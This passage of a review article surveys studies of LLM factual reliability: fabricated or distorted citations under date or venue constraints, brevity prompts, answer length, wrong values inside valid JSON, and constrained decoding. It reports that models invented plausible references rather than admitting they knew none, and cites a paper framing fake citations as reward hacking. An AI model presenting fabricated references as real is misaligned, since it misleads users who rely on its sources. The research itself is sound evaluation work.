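Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, include the comparison that the journal experiment lacks. They asked four models to answer each of 144 academic questions in a paragraph with five references, again without web search. In one condition, the references also had to come from a set range of years, typically the five years up to 2025. The bibliographic fields and number of references stayed the same, so any difference comes from the content constraint.

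At most 2.6% of the references fell outside the date range, but the share that a program could match to real papers fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o has no thinking mode, so a model can follow a content constraint at the expense of truth without one.

In sharp contrast, 66 to 75% of references broke the journal rule when thinking was off or minimal. A rule about years may be easier to follow because the model can write any number in the field, whereas following the journal rule means recalling what kind of publication a paper appeared in. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation is only a guess.

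The date range probably excluded most of the papers that these older models knew well. The models failed mainly by writing plausible references instead of giving fewer or admitting that they knew of no suitable papers. Some of these references may have been real papers with altered dates, but Zhao and colleagues did not count those separately. Their program scores each reference from 0 to 1 and accepts it as real at 0.85. A real paper whose year was off by more than one could score 0.85 at most, so even a small mismatch in the title would keep it from being accepted as real.

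Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found a similar effect with a looser request. When ten models had to give "recent and influential" references, 74.1% of those references did not match a real paper closely enough to count as genuine, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" ones. Every model had a higher rate for recent references. Both figures are well above the overall rate of about 42%, so they presumably come from only some of the prompts. A real paper with a false date could still count as genuine, because a matching title and authors are enough.

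### Why distorted references are hard to catch

One of Niimi's models cited an invented paper, "Privacy-preserving knowledge distillation: A review and outlook", and attributed it to the journal IEEE Access. A reader who searches for that title finds nothing. A search for Autoformer finds a real paper by the right authors, so the reader also has to compare the journal, volume and pages to notice the distortion.

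Automatic checks can have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues' program gives the title 60% of the score, the authors 20%, the year 15% and the venue only 5%, so the false Autoformer reference would score about 0.95 and count as an existing paper. Naser's score leaves out the venue. Both programs mainly test whether a paper exists, and the Autoformer paper does exist. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, also lists wrong venues and years among the errors that surface matching tends to miss.

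*CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 792 physics references, some correct, some real papers with altered details, and some invented. It used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-5.4 with web search scored 83.9 on invented papers and 61.8 on altered ones. The researchers' own system, which retrieves the closest real paper and compares the details, scored 98.3 and 81.7. Altered references were harder for every system tested. A language model made the alterations on purpose, and the standard reference format in the test left out the journal, so these scores may not carry over exactly to cases like Autoformer.

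Errors of this kind have appeared in published papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers and classified 30 as hallucinated. One had the title and venue of a real paper, but every author was wrong and no paper in those proceedings started on the page given. People also get page numbers wrong, so a wrong detail does not by itself show that a model wrote the reference.

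In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) treats wrong details in a reference as an ordinary error if they still lead to the same work. Such a reference arguably does less harm than an invented one because the reader can still find the paper. This distinction makes sense for a mistyped page number. It is less convincing when the user asked specifically for journal articles, because the false detail made the paper seem to qualify.

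The same problem could be more serious in law. Niimi imagines a model presenting a lower-court ruling as a Supreme Court decision because the user asked for binding precedent. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collects related errors from real court filings. One attorney cited a real case number under the name of a different case, and another filing attributed a quotation to a Supreme Court decision that does not contain it. The filings do not record what anyone asked a model to do, so they are not evidence that a constraint caused the errors.

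Liu and colleagues also inserted errors into legal briefs and gave models search tools to find them. Most models found over 80% of the citations to nonexistent cases. GPT-5, which found the most errors overall, caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page references. A model can check a quotation against the text of a decision, but the page numbers for many decisions are available only in paid databases. Only about 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an inserted error.

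## Do length limits and item counts make answers less true?

Niimi's prompt also limited length by asking for exactly ten references and no explanation. Developers often ask for short answers because they cost less and arrive faster. Such limits seem to have mixed effects on accuracy. Many models became less likely to reject a false story when told to be brief, but in a separate experiment shorter answers contained a smaller share of false claims. These findings are compatible because an answer can omit a needed correction without stating anything false.

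### Brief answers to questions based on satire

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 876 questions in English, French and Spanish, generated from satirical outlets such as The Onion and from ironic or misleading forum posts. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, wins the elections. In the paper's example of a failed answer, a model names Italy and describes a nonexistent confidential agreement between the French and Italian governments.

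About half the questions came with no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives before the user's question) or with a neutral one. For the rest, the system prompt included an instruction to give a concise, brief or short answer, or "a few words". None of these instructions set an exact limit.

Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse with the brief prompts, and the largest drop was 20%. The eleven were three Claude models, two Mistral models, two Llama models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2 and the newer of two versions of DeepSeek V3. The older DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Max showed no significant change. With about 440 answers per group, the test could easily miss a drop of around five points, so some of these six may also have done slightly worse.

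The score measures only whether an answer avoided presenting the satirical story as true, as judged by a majority vote of three language models. A model could pass by saying it knew of no such event. If the question was reasonable and only the satirical answer was false, any other answer passed, even a wrong one. Le Jeune and colleagues report the brevity effect only for these questions, so it may not extend to ordinary factual ones.

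Each model also gave 446 brief answers and 430 neutral ones, so the two groups cannot contain exactly the same questions. If the brief group had harder questions, every model would look worse with brief prompts. This might explain a difference of a few points, but is unlikely to explain a drop of 20%.

### Does a correction need more room?

The researchers work for Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI systems. In its blog post on the results, Giskard recommends testing brief prompts before using them. It has a commercial interest in that advice, although it has published the code and a set of the questions. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public bank Bpifrance are research and funding partners.

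Dora (2025) argues in the blog post *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that a good rebuttal usually takes more words than a direct answer. A model that has to be brief must then either give a short false answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful.

This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The brief prompts always left room for a reply such as "No country has such a plan", which is six words long and would have passed, so lack of space cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the instruction makes a bare answer, such as the name of a country, look like what the user wants. Dora also writes that models "consistently" put brevity ahead of accuracy. That is too strong, because six models did not change significantly and even the worst-affected one changed only a minority of its answers.

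These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study left out reasoning models, which generate reasoning before they answer. Giskard later tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that the newest flagship models were not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting a false claim that the user stated outright, but no better at detecting one built into a question. The post does not compare neutral prompts with prompts that ask for brief answers, so it does not show whether asking for brevity still makes newer models less factual.

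### Longer answers contain more false claims

Factual precision is the share of an answer's separate claims that are supported:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, changing only the requested length. A program split each biography into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, Google. The program's verdicts matched those of human checkers on 89% of 786 sampled claims.

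Precision fell from 94.5% for biographies of about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. These drops are small, but the added text is less accurate than the averages suggest. If the number of claims is proportional to length, about 10.5% of the claims in a biography's additional 400 words are unsupported, compared with 5.5% in a 100-word biography.

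Factual precision counts only what an answer states. Suppose a user asks when Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, and a model gives one of these two invented answers:

- Short: "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics for 1921."
- Long: "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics for 1921. It was for his work on the photoelectric effect, not for relativity. The prize was announced in November 1922, and he collected it in Stockholm that December."

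The short answer contains two claims, that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics and that it was the prize for 1921. Both are true, so its precision is 2/2, or 100%. The long answer contains those two claims and four more: the prize was for the photoelectric effect, it was not for relativity, the announcement came in November 1922, and Einstein collected the prize in Stockholm that December. The last claim is false because he was in Japan then, so the long answer's precision is 5/6, or 83%.

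Most people who asked that question would still be better off with the long answer, because the short one leaves them believing that the prize was for relativity. A factual precision score does not penalize this kind of failure, but the Phare judges look for it. A developer who chose a word limit by factual precision alone would therefore pick the short answer.

### Why precision falls with length

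Zhao, Liu and colleagues considered three explanations. Early errors might lead to later ones, a long text might be harder for the model to keep track of, or the model might run out of facts it knows well.

To test the first explanation, they put a false date in the opening sentence of each biography and had the model continue. The precision of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the rest of the biography was no worse than usual. The length of the preceding text did not affect the precision of new text. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several, which supports the third explanation. The model presumably starts with its most reliable facts and has to use less certain details to reach the requested length.

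GPT-4o's resistance to one planted error may not hold for every model. According to the subtitle of *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models. The paper made the decoder's choices less risky during generation and measured unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. Their share fell by 13 to 33 percentage points, while length changed by less than 0.5%. The researchers chose the best setting for each case after seeing the results, so these figures are an upper limit. They still show that the share of unsupported claims can change a great deal while length barely changes.

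### A longer, structured answer with fewer detected errors

One recent result seems to contradict the biography study. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, needed long answers to test their hallucination detector. They used LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and added an instruction to write about 180 words on three numbered aspects of the subject, with four to five sentences on each. A second version asked for about 750 words on ten aspects.

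The table shows the share of answers that a language model judged to be hallucinated. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Original prompt | 180 words, 3 aspects | 750 words, 10 aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 83.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8% | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 92.9% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

The rate hardly changed in the third model, which, unlike the first two, has not been trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the instruction itself caused the drop in the other two.

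The judge gave one verdict on each whole answer, so an answer with more claims was more likely to fail. If 5% of claims were false and errors were independent, 40% of answers with ten claims would contain at least one error, compared with 87% of answers with forty. Yet the two instruction-trained models had their lowest error rates on the longest answers, and it seems unlikely that this happened because the same claims became true.

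The models seem more likely to have made a different kind of claim. Asking for several sentences on each of three aspects encourages general statements, which are harder to get wrong. A model is less likely to make an error in writing "The Hendra virus can infect horses and people" than in giving the date, place and death toll of an outbreak. Fujikawa and Sato also suggest that the instruction may have changed which claims the models made, though they call this provisional.

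The judge could also account for part of the drop. GPT-5 mini assessed the answers from its own knowledge, without reference answers or a web search, and it may rate neatly organized answers more favorably. Its 95.3% agreement with human labels comes from a different set of questions, which did have reference answers. Separating these explanations would require splitting the answers into claims, as in the biography study, and comparing how specific the claims are as well as how many are true.

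### When brevity improves accuracy

Brevity can also help on questions with a single correct answer. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, compared small and large models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense, and the small models did better on 115 of them. Hakim then reran those 115 problems on seven models, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose 26.3 percentage points from 40.2%, while the small models' accuracy fell 3.1 points.

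Hakim attributes the gain to large models introducing errors when they write too much. But the gain is probably smaller than it looks because of how the problems were chosen. Large models tended to get these problems wrong, and the software always picked the most probable token, so the same prompt would reproduce the same mistakes. Almost any change to the prompt would change some answers, and since most of the original answers were wrong, those changes would raise the score more often than lower it. A fair estimate would also need the other 1,370 problems, where a word limit might well lower accuracy.

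The benefit was uneven even within the selected problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap between small and large models widened slightly under the word limit. Asking for the answer alone reduced accuracy for both groups, so some written reasoning was evidently useful. These findings do not conflict with the Phare result, because a mathematics problem with a sound premise contains no error that a short answer could leave uncorrected.

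### Exact item counts

The evidence on fixed item counts is thin. Neither Niimi nor Usman varied the required number of items on its own. Fujikawa and Sato raised the number of aspects from three to ten, but they also raised the word count. "Aspect" is also such a loose category that a model can nearly always find another one.

A better test would use lists whose true length is known. Germany, for example, borders nine countries. A model told to name exactly ten can break the constraint by listing nine and saying there is no tenth, or it can add a country that does not border Germany. Asking the same model for "all" the neighbors, and for "up to ten", would show whether requiring exactly ten caused the error or the model would have made it anyway.

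In most real requests, enough true items exist, but the model may not have learned them all. The biography study is the closest evidence for this case, because a requested length works like a loose quota for facts. Research on reasoning length provides similar evidence. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 models factual questions and varied the length of their reasoning. Most models were told to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, longer reasoning raised the share of wrong answers on one benchmark by 25%, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

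A fixed count might also lead a model to make more false statements, because it would attempt items that it would otherwise leave out. If so, false items should be more common near the end of a long list, and there should be fewer of them if the prompt said "up to ten" rather than "ten". Both predictions are inferred from experiments on length and thinking, which support them much less strongly than a direct test of counts would.

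### Word limits in summaries

A word limit on a summary raises a different problem. The source document supplies the facts, so the model does not have to search its memory for more, but it may drop a qualification to fit the limit. Suppose a report states that a drug reduced symptoms in mice but had no effect in people. If the summary keeps only "the drug reduced symptoms", a lenient checker could find support for it in the report, but a reader would wrongly think the drug works in people.

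The Phare and biography experiments both tested answers from memory, so neither shows how often this happens in summaries. An experiment on summaries would need to check for missing qualifications as well as unsupported claims, and compare each short summary with a longer one by the same model. Otherwise, the shortest summaries could get the best scores because they contain the fewest claims.

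## How often is correctly formatted output wrong?

Most fields in a business form have a true answer. An invoice states a total, and a meeting transcript records who agreed to do what, so the model only has to find the value and copy it into the right field. Recent models usually return valid JSON on such tasks, but many of the values are wrong. The format probably causes fewer of these errors than a reader might infer from the error rate. Studies that vary the format mostly find changes in whether software can read the answer. The clearest losses in reading accuracy occur in small, older models.

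### Valid JSON with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* tested 21 models on records that each contain a source text, a question and a schema. The sources are Wikipedia passages, PDF documents and meeting transcripts. The models received every source as text, so poor image or speech recognition could not affect the ranking.

The main measure is value accuracy, the share of fields in a structured output whose values are correct:

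value accuracy = fields with the correct value ÷ fields in the reference answer

Each item in a list counts as a separate field. Across the three sources combined, every model's output fit the schema more than 84% of the time, but no model's value accuracy exceeded 80.4%. The table shows the model with the highest value accuracy for each source.

| Source | Records | Best model | Output fits the schema | Value accuracy |
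|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| PDF documents | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

In one meeting, the participants discussed the target market for a product. The first line below is the reference answer, and the second is what a model returned:

```
{"target_market_age": "15 to 35 years"}
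{"target_market_age": "25 to 35"}
```

Both lines are valid JSON with text in a text field, so a program would accept either. But nobody in the meeting gave 25 as the lower limit, and a marketing team that relied on the second line would ignore customers aged 15 to 24.

### What the score counts as wrong

Value accuracy requires an exact match, so a model that wrote "15 to 35" without "years" would also have scored zero. A model that gave a book's ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:" did score zero, as did one that wrote "First of December" instead of "December 1st". A list with the right items in a different order also loses credit.

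Some schemas make a perfect score almost impossible. In the paper's sample record, the question is whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality. The schema requires two names, two nationalities, a true-or-false answer and a free-text explanation. A model is unlikely to word the explanation exactly like the reference, so it could get the other five fields right and still score only 83%. The paper does not report how many schemas include such a field.

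The benchmark also scores every value as zero when the output does not fit the schema. This inflates the published range of 17 to 31% wrong values on the Wikipedia passages. GPT-OSS 20B had the 31% rate, and about 14% of its outputs did not fit the schema. Dividing each model's value accuracy by its share of valid outputs gives a range of 15 to 24% wrong values inside valid JSON. By this measure, GPT-OSS 20B rises from last place to thirteenth.

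Even that range counts some mostly right answers as wrong. On the Wikipedia passages, an output whose fields differ too much from the reference gets no credit, so a model that leaves out one of four expected list items scores zero, not 75%. A softer measure gives partial credit for words shared with the reference, but still gives zero to invalid and incomplete outputs. It raises GPT-5.4's score on the passages from 82.5% to 88.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the meetings from 23.7% to 46.4%. Questions about meetings often ask for things like "key technical decisions", which people can describe in many ways, so the 23.7% score does not mean that three quarters of the values were false.

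Every model answered in JSON, so these scores do not show how many errors the format caused. A free-text baseline would be fairly easy to add for the Wikipedia passages, because they come from a question-answering dataset that already has short plain-text answers.

One of the 21 models, Interfaze-Beta, appears to be the researchers' own. It came sixth.

### Does enforcing the schema change the values?

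The benchmark includes a small experiment that varies how strictly the provider enforces the format. Three models answered the 115 meeting questions with the schema in the prompt, then again with the same prompt and the provider also enforcing the schema. Value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The last column below divides value accuracy by the share of valid outputs, as before.

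| Model | Output fits the schema | Value accuracy | Value accuracy in valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Almost all of the change comes from the number of valid outputs. The values in those outputs were about as accurate as before, although the two sets of valid outputs do not cover exactly the same meetings. Enforcement should have made every output valid, but it did not, and GPT-5.4 got worse. The models could write at most 2,048 tokens, so some outputs may have ended before the JSON was complete.

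With only 115 records, this experiment could easily miss a small effect, and it too has no free-text answers for comparison.

### Small models and missing content

Chavan (2026) found similar results in five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. Each model did 14 tasks, such as copying data from a receipt, first without enforcement and then with each of two constrained-decoding programs. The tasks and the rule for choosing tokens stayed the same.

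Chavan scores structure and content separately. The structure score measures whether the output fits the schema, and enforcement raised it to 100% for every model. The content scores below are for XGrammar, the faster of the two programs.

| Model | Fits schema without enforcement | Content score without enforcement | Content score with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
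| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 92.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The content scores seem to rise a lot with enforcement, but without it they are just below the share of valid outputs, as one would expect if invalid outputs score zero for content. If so, Llama 3.2 1B already scored about 98% on the tasks where its output was valid.

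In the receipt task, two models scored zero without enforcement because they wrote a price as text ("4.98" or "$4.98") where the schema required a number. With enforcement, they wrote the number 4.98 and got full marks. The difference matters for a program that adds up the prices, but a person would have read the right price both times.

Enforcement did not help when a model left out part of the task. One request required a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B produced only the search, with or without enforcement, and the schema accepted this because it required just one call. Llama 3.2 1B produced both calls under XGrammar and scored 100%, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring checked only whether the email had a body.

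Chavan concludes that larger models make fewer content errors even among valid outputs. Scores rise with size, but the evidence is limited. The smallest model's 5.7-point loss under XGrammar equals 0.8 of one task out of 14, which is what it lost for the missing email. Only the three extraction tasks compare values with a source. *The Structured Output Benchmark* found no clear relationship with size, and Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored about the same as GPT-5 on the Wikipedia passages.

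### When the schema is too large or complicated

Schema enforcement has a different problem with long forms. In *ExtractBench*, which separates omitted values from invented ones, Ferguson and colleagues asked six models to extract data from 35 PDFs. They ran every extraction twice with the same documents, models and scoring, first with the schema in the prompt and then with it supplied through the provider's structured mode, which enforces it.

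The researchers conclude that structured mode lowers both validity and accuracy. Valid outputs fell from 107 of 210 to 77, mostly because all three providers rejected the résumé schema on submission, before any model processed a résumé. These rejections eliminated 26 valid outputs.

The table gives the share of fields that passed, averaged over the six models. An invalid output fails in every field.

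| Documents | Schema in the prompt | Structured mode |
|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 56.3% | 54.2% |
| Research papers | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| Sports results | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| Résumés | 18.4% | 0% (schema rejected) |
| Company financial reports | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports 14.7% for research papers and 7.3% for sports results in structured mode, but its results for the individual models add up to the higher figures shown here. With the higher figures and without the résumés, 604 fields passed with the schema in the prompt and 608 in structured mode, so the overall loss of accuracy comes from the rejected résumé schema.

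This total combines large changes in both directions. GPT-5.2 rose from 6.2% to 51.0% on research papers, where it had produced only one valid output out of six without enforcement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 49.0% to zero on the same papers, and GPT-5 fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may leave a model less capacity for reading the document. That is possible, but the loss was 22 fields, which is also about how many would be lost if two documents out of ten failed.

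The financial reports needed a schema with 369 fields, and none of the 42 attempts produced valid output in either mode. A complete answer averaged about 24,400 tokens. With the schema in the prompt, 39 of the 42 failures were empty replies or JSON with an extra comma before a closing bracket. Strict software can't read JSON with an extra comma even if every value in it is correct, so the 0% rate of valid output doesn't show how many of the values were correct.

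### JSON compared with free text

*The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) includes a free-text baseline. It tested eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage. The models answered either in free text or in enforced JSON with a single answer field, which could be null if the passage held no answer. The questions, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the rule for choosing tokens stayed the same, but the prompt varied because the researchers picked the best one for each model and format.

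All six models trained to follow instructions scored lower in JSON, by 2.4 to 11.3 points. For example, one passage on steam engines describes how engineers lengthened the rubbing surfaces of a valve and what effect this had. When asked how they did it, Llama 3.1 gave the correct method in free text but copied the effect in JSON. A program would accept the JSON answer, and here the format does seem to have changed what the model answered.

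Schall and de Melo write that base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, often benefit from the constraint. On this test, only two of the five improved. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 42.5% to 59.6% and Mistral 7B's rose by about seven points, while the other three models' scores fell by 17 to 34 points.

The scoring may favor free text. An answer passes if it contains the correct phrase anywhere in up to 64 tokens, so a model that writes a full sentence has more chances to include it than one that fills a field with a few words. This could explain some of the drop, but not answers like the one about the valve.

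The same models also wrote short biographies from memory. Five of the six instruction-trained models had a higher share of supported claims in JSON than in free text, but most of them also made far fewer claims. Llama 3 8B made about 45 per biography in JSON and 103 in free text. Since the share of supported claims tends to fall as text gets longer, the JSON syntax may have had little to do with the improvement. When asked for a person's birth year, birthplace and occupation in JSON, five of the six scored within four points of their free-text result.

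These are old, small models, and newer ones may do better. Lee and colleagues found little or no format tax for most recent commercial models, although they tested reasoning and writing, not extraction. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, also studied reasoning, using GPT-4o on eight tasks, and tried to separate the effects of the output format and the instruction. Simple score comparisons showed a mix of gains, losses and no change. Their causal analysis found no effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and in three of the other five, the instructions also contributed.

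That analysis is a good reason not to attribute every difference in scores to the format. However, failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, and a result on reasoning tasks may not apply to a long invoice.

### JSON compared with other formats

The largest differences appear between structured formats. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues asked 13 open models to pick out names and other details from text and return them as JSON, XML (an older format that marks each value with tags) or simple pairs of names and values. With standard prompts and programs for reading the answers, F1 scores differed by 2 to 46 points depending on the format.

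A difference of 46 points may not mean that the model understood the text in only one format, since an older experiment suggests another explanation for at least some cases. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (2024) compared JSON with YAML, a format that uses indentation instead of brackets, for extracting terms from scientific papers. Gemma and Mistral had gaps of about 16 points, while ChatGPT and Llama had much smaller ones.

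In YAML, Mistral often wrote separate entries called "Task_1" and "Task_2" where the scoring program required one entry called "Task" with several values, so correct terms could lose credit. This is a labeling error. A developer would have to fix it before using the output, but a reader could still learn from the list which tasks the paper covered.

### Errors the format creates and errors it hides

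Format clearly affects which structural errors a model makes. It may write a price as text, put a value under the wrong name or leave out a bracket in one format but not in another. Enforcing the format fixes many of these errors, although a provider may reject a complicated schema. Format can also change what a small model extracts from a passage, as it did with the steam engine. None of these experiments compares JSON with free text for extraction by a current large model, so it is not yet known how many of such a model's wrong values the format causes.

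The misreported target age may be an error that the format hides but does not cause. *The Structured Output Benchmark* describes such errors as harder to catch in a JSON field because the value looks authoritative. This is plausible, since a sentence might include a quotation or express doubt that a field leaves out, but the researchers did not test whether people catch fewer errors in JSON than in prose.

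Schema enforcement can also hide errors by removing the crash that would have alerted someone. When the provider enforced the schema for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of valid outputs rose by 9.6 points, but value accuracy rose by only 3.3. The remaining 6.3 points are values that didn't match the reference but were now in valid JSON, though some were probably correct answers in different words. Before enforcement, the program would have rejected those outputs and a developer might have looked at them. Afterward, someone has to check the values against the source to find the false ones.

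## Does the loss come from the prompt or from the decoder?

Researchers debate this question mostly for reasoning tasks such as mathematics, where asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing it in the decoder could each lower accuracy. In the broadest comparison so far, asking causes most of the average loss, though enforcement does far more damage to a few models. Researchers also disagree about whether a right answer in the wrong format should count as right.

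### The dispute over JSON mode

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on reasoning tasks under increasingly strict formats. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of several names. The models answered in free text, followed a prompt that asked for JSON or a similar format, or ran in JSON mode. Scores generally fell as the format became stricter. When a model answered in free text and converted its answer afterward, its score hardly dropped.

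The order of the fields explains some of the loss. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode wrote the answer before the reason every time. One GSM8K problem is to calculate a week's pay for 40 hours at $10 an hour plus 5 hours at 1.2 times that rate. In free text, the model worked out $400 and $60 and added them. A model that fills in the answer first has to produce 460 before writing any of these steps, and even a correct explanation in the next field can't change that answer.

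Naming the fields in the prompt also lowered scores. On GSM8K, asking only for JSON had very little effect on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the prompt specified the fields as well, Claude's score fell from 87% to 23% and GPT-3.5's from 75% to 49%. Parsing errors may explain much of Claude's drop, since 60% of its JSON answers to these problems had them. GPT-3.5's answers had almost none, so parsing errors don't explain its drop.

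The company .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software, published a reply, *Say What You Mean*, in which Kurt pointed out that the free-text and JSON-mode prompts were different. The free-text prompt for Last Letter described how to lay out the answer. A JSON-mode prompt for the same task included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, list the fields or mention JSON.

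Kurt also objected to the scoring. Tam and colleagues used a second language model to find the final answer in each response. On one set of recorded free-text responses, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model, and 61% with Kurt's more flexible patterns. The responses were the same each time, so the choice of parser alone could change the score by 26 points.

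Kurt then reran Last Letter on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that showed the JSON fields and a complete example. Accuracy was 73% when the prompt only requested JSON and 77% when the decoder enforced it. The difference is about six questions out of 150, so it could be chance, but it is not the sharp drop that the original paper reported. dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* calls the rebuttal "very compelling" for this model, though its title maintains the broader concern.

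Kurt was right that the original experiment did not isolate the decoder. His own comparison did, but it could not show that JSON is harmless compared with free text, because his JSON and free-text prompts differed too. Tam and colleagues were right that free text often did better and that a model needs to reason before it answers. Their later test of GPT-4o mini, with OpenAI's strict schema enforcement, already hinted that the decoder was not the main problem:

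| Task | Free text | Format requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| Last Letter | 83.1% | 84.7% | 86.1% |

Enforcement beat a mere request on all three tasks, although the gaps on the last two are smaller than the variation between prompts.

### What masking does to the probabilities

Masking is the step in constrained decoding that sets the probability of invalid tokens to zero. The software then renormalizes, which means scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again:

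new probability of an allowed token = its old probability ÷ Z

Z is the total old probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a model is filling in the customer's sentiment on the ticket without a transcript, and each possible value is a single token. The schema lists three sentiments and no escape value. The sentiments' old probabilities are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, so Z is 0.10.

| Value | Before masking | After masking |
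|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.90 | 0 |
| frustrated | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| negative | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| mixed | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The model gave "frustrated" a probability of 4%, but it will now write that word 40% of the time. Many systems always pick the most probable token, and those will write "frustrated" every time. The finished form does not record that the model put 90% of its probability on a value the schema did not allow.

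### When a valid token leads to a wrong value

Masking checks whether the next token could still lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to reach one from that token. Suppose a user asks for a meeting of an hour and a half, and the form requires a whole number of minutes. The model's first token is "1" with probability 0.6, usually as the start of "1.5 hours", and "90" with probability 0.4. Without masking, the model would turn the "1" into a valid whole number only a tenth of the time, whereas "90" is always valid.

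The decoder allows the "1", because a whole number can begin with 1. It then blocks the decimal point, so the model has to finish with a whole number such as 1, 10 or 15. As a result, 60% of the entries begin with 1 and are wrong, and the other 40% are right.

The result would be quite different if the model wrote complete entries freely and the software threw away the invalid ones:

- Entries starting with "1": 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
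- Entries of "90": 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

Only 0.46 of the original probability survives. Of that, "90" has 0.40 ÷ 0.46, or 87%, and entries starting with "1" have 13%.

Grammar-aligned decoding aims for this 13/87 split. Lee and colleagues describe its goal as keeping the model's relative probabilities for whole outputs while excluding only the invalid ones. Computing this exactly is impractical for most formats, so the methods approximate it. Discarding invalid outputs and trying again would be exact but far too slow for a long form. With twenty independent fields like this one, about one attempt in 5.5 million would be valid.

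Better sampling would not help with the ticket, though. Grammar-aligned decoding corrects the relative probabilities of the outputs the schema permits, but none of those outputs contains "unknown", so the split is the same 40/30/30 as with ordinary masking.

### When masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot reduce accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt must be the same with and without the mask, and so must any reasoning that comes before the answer. The format must also allow the true answer. The probability of that answer then becomes:

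probability with masking = probability without masking ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)

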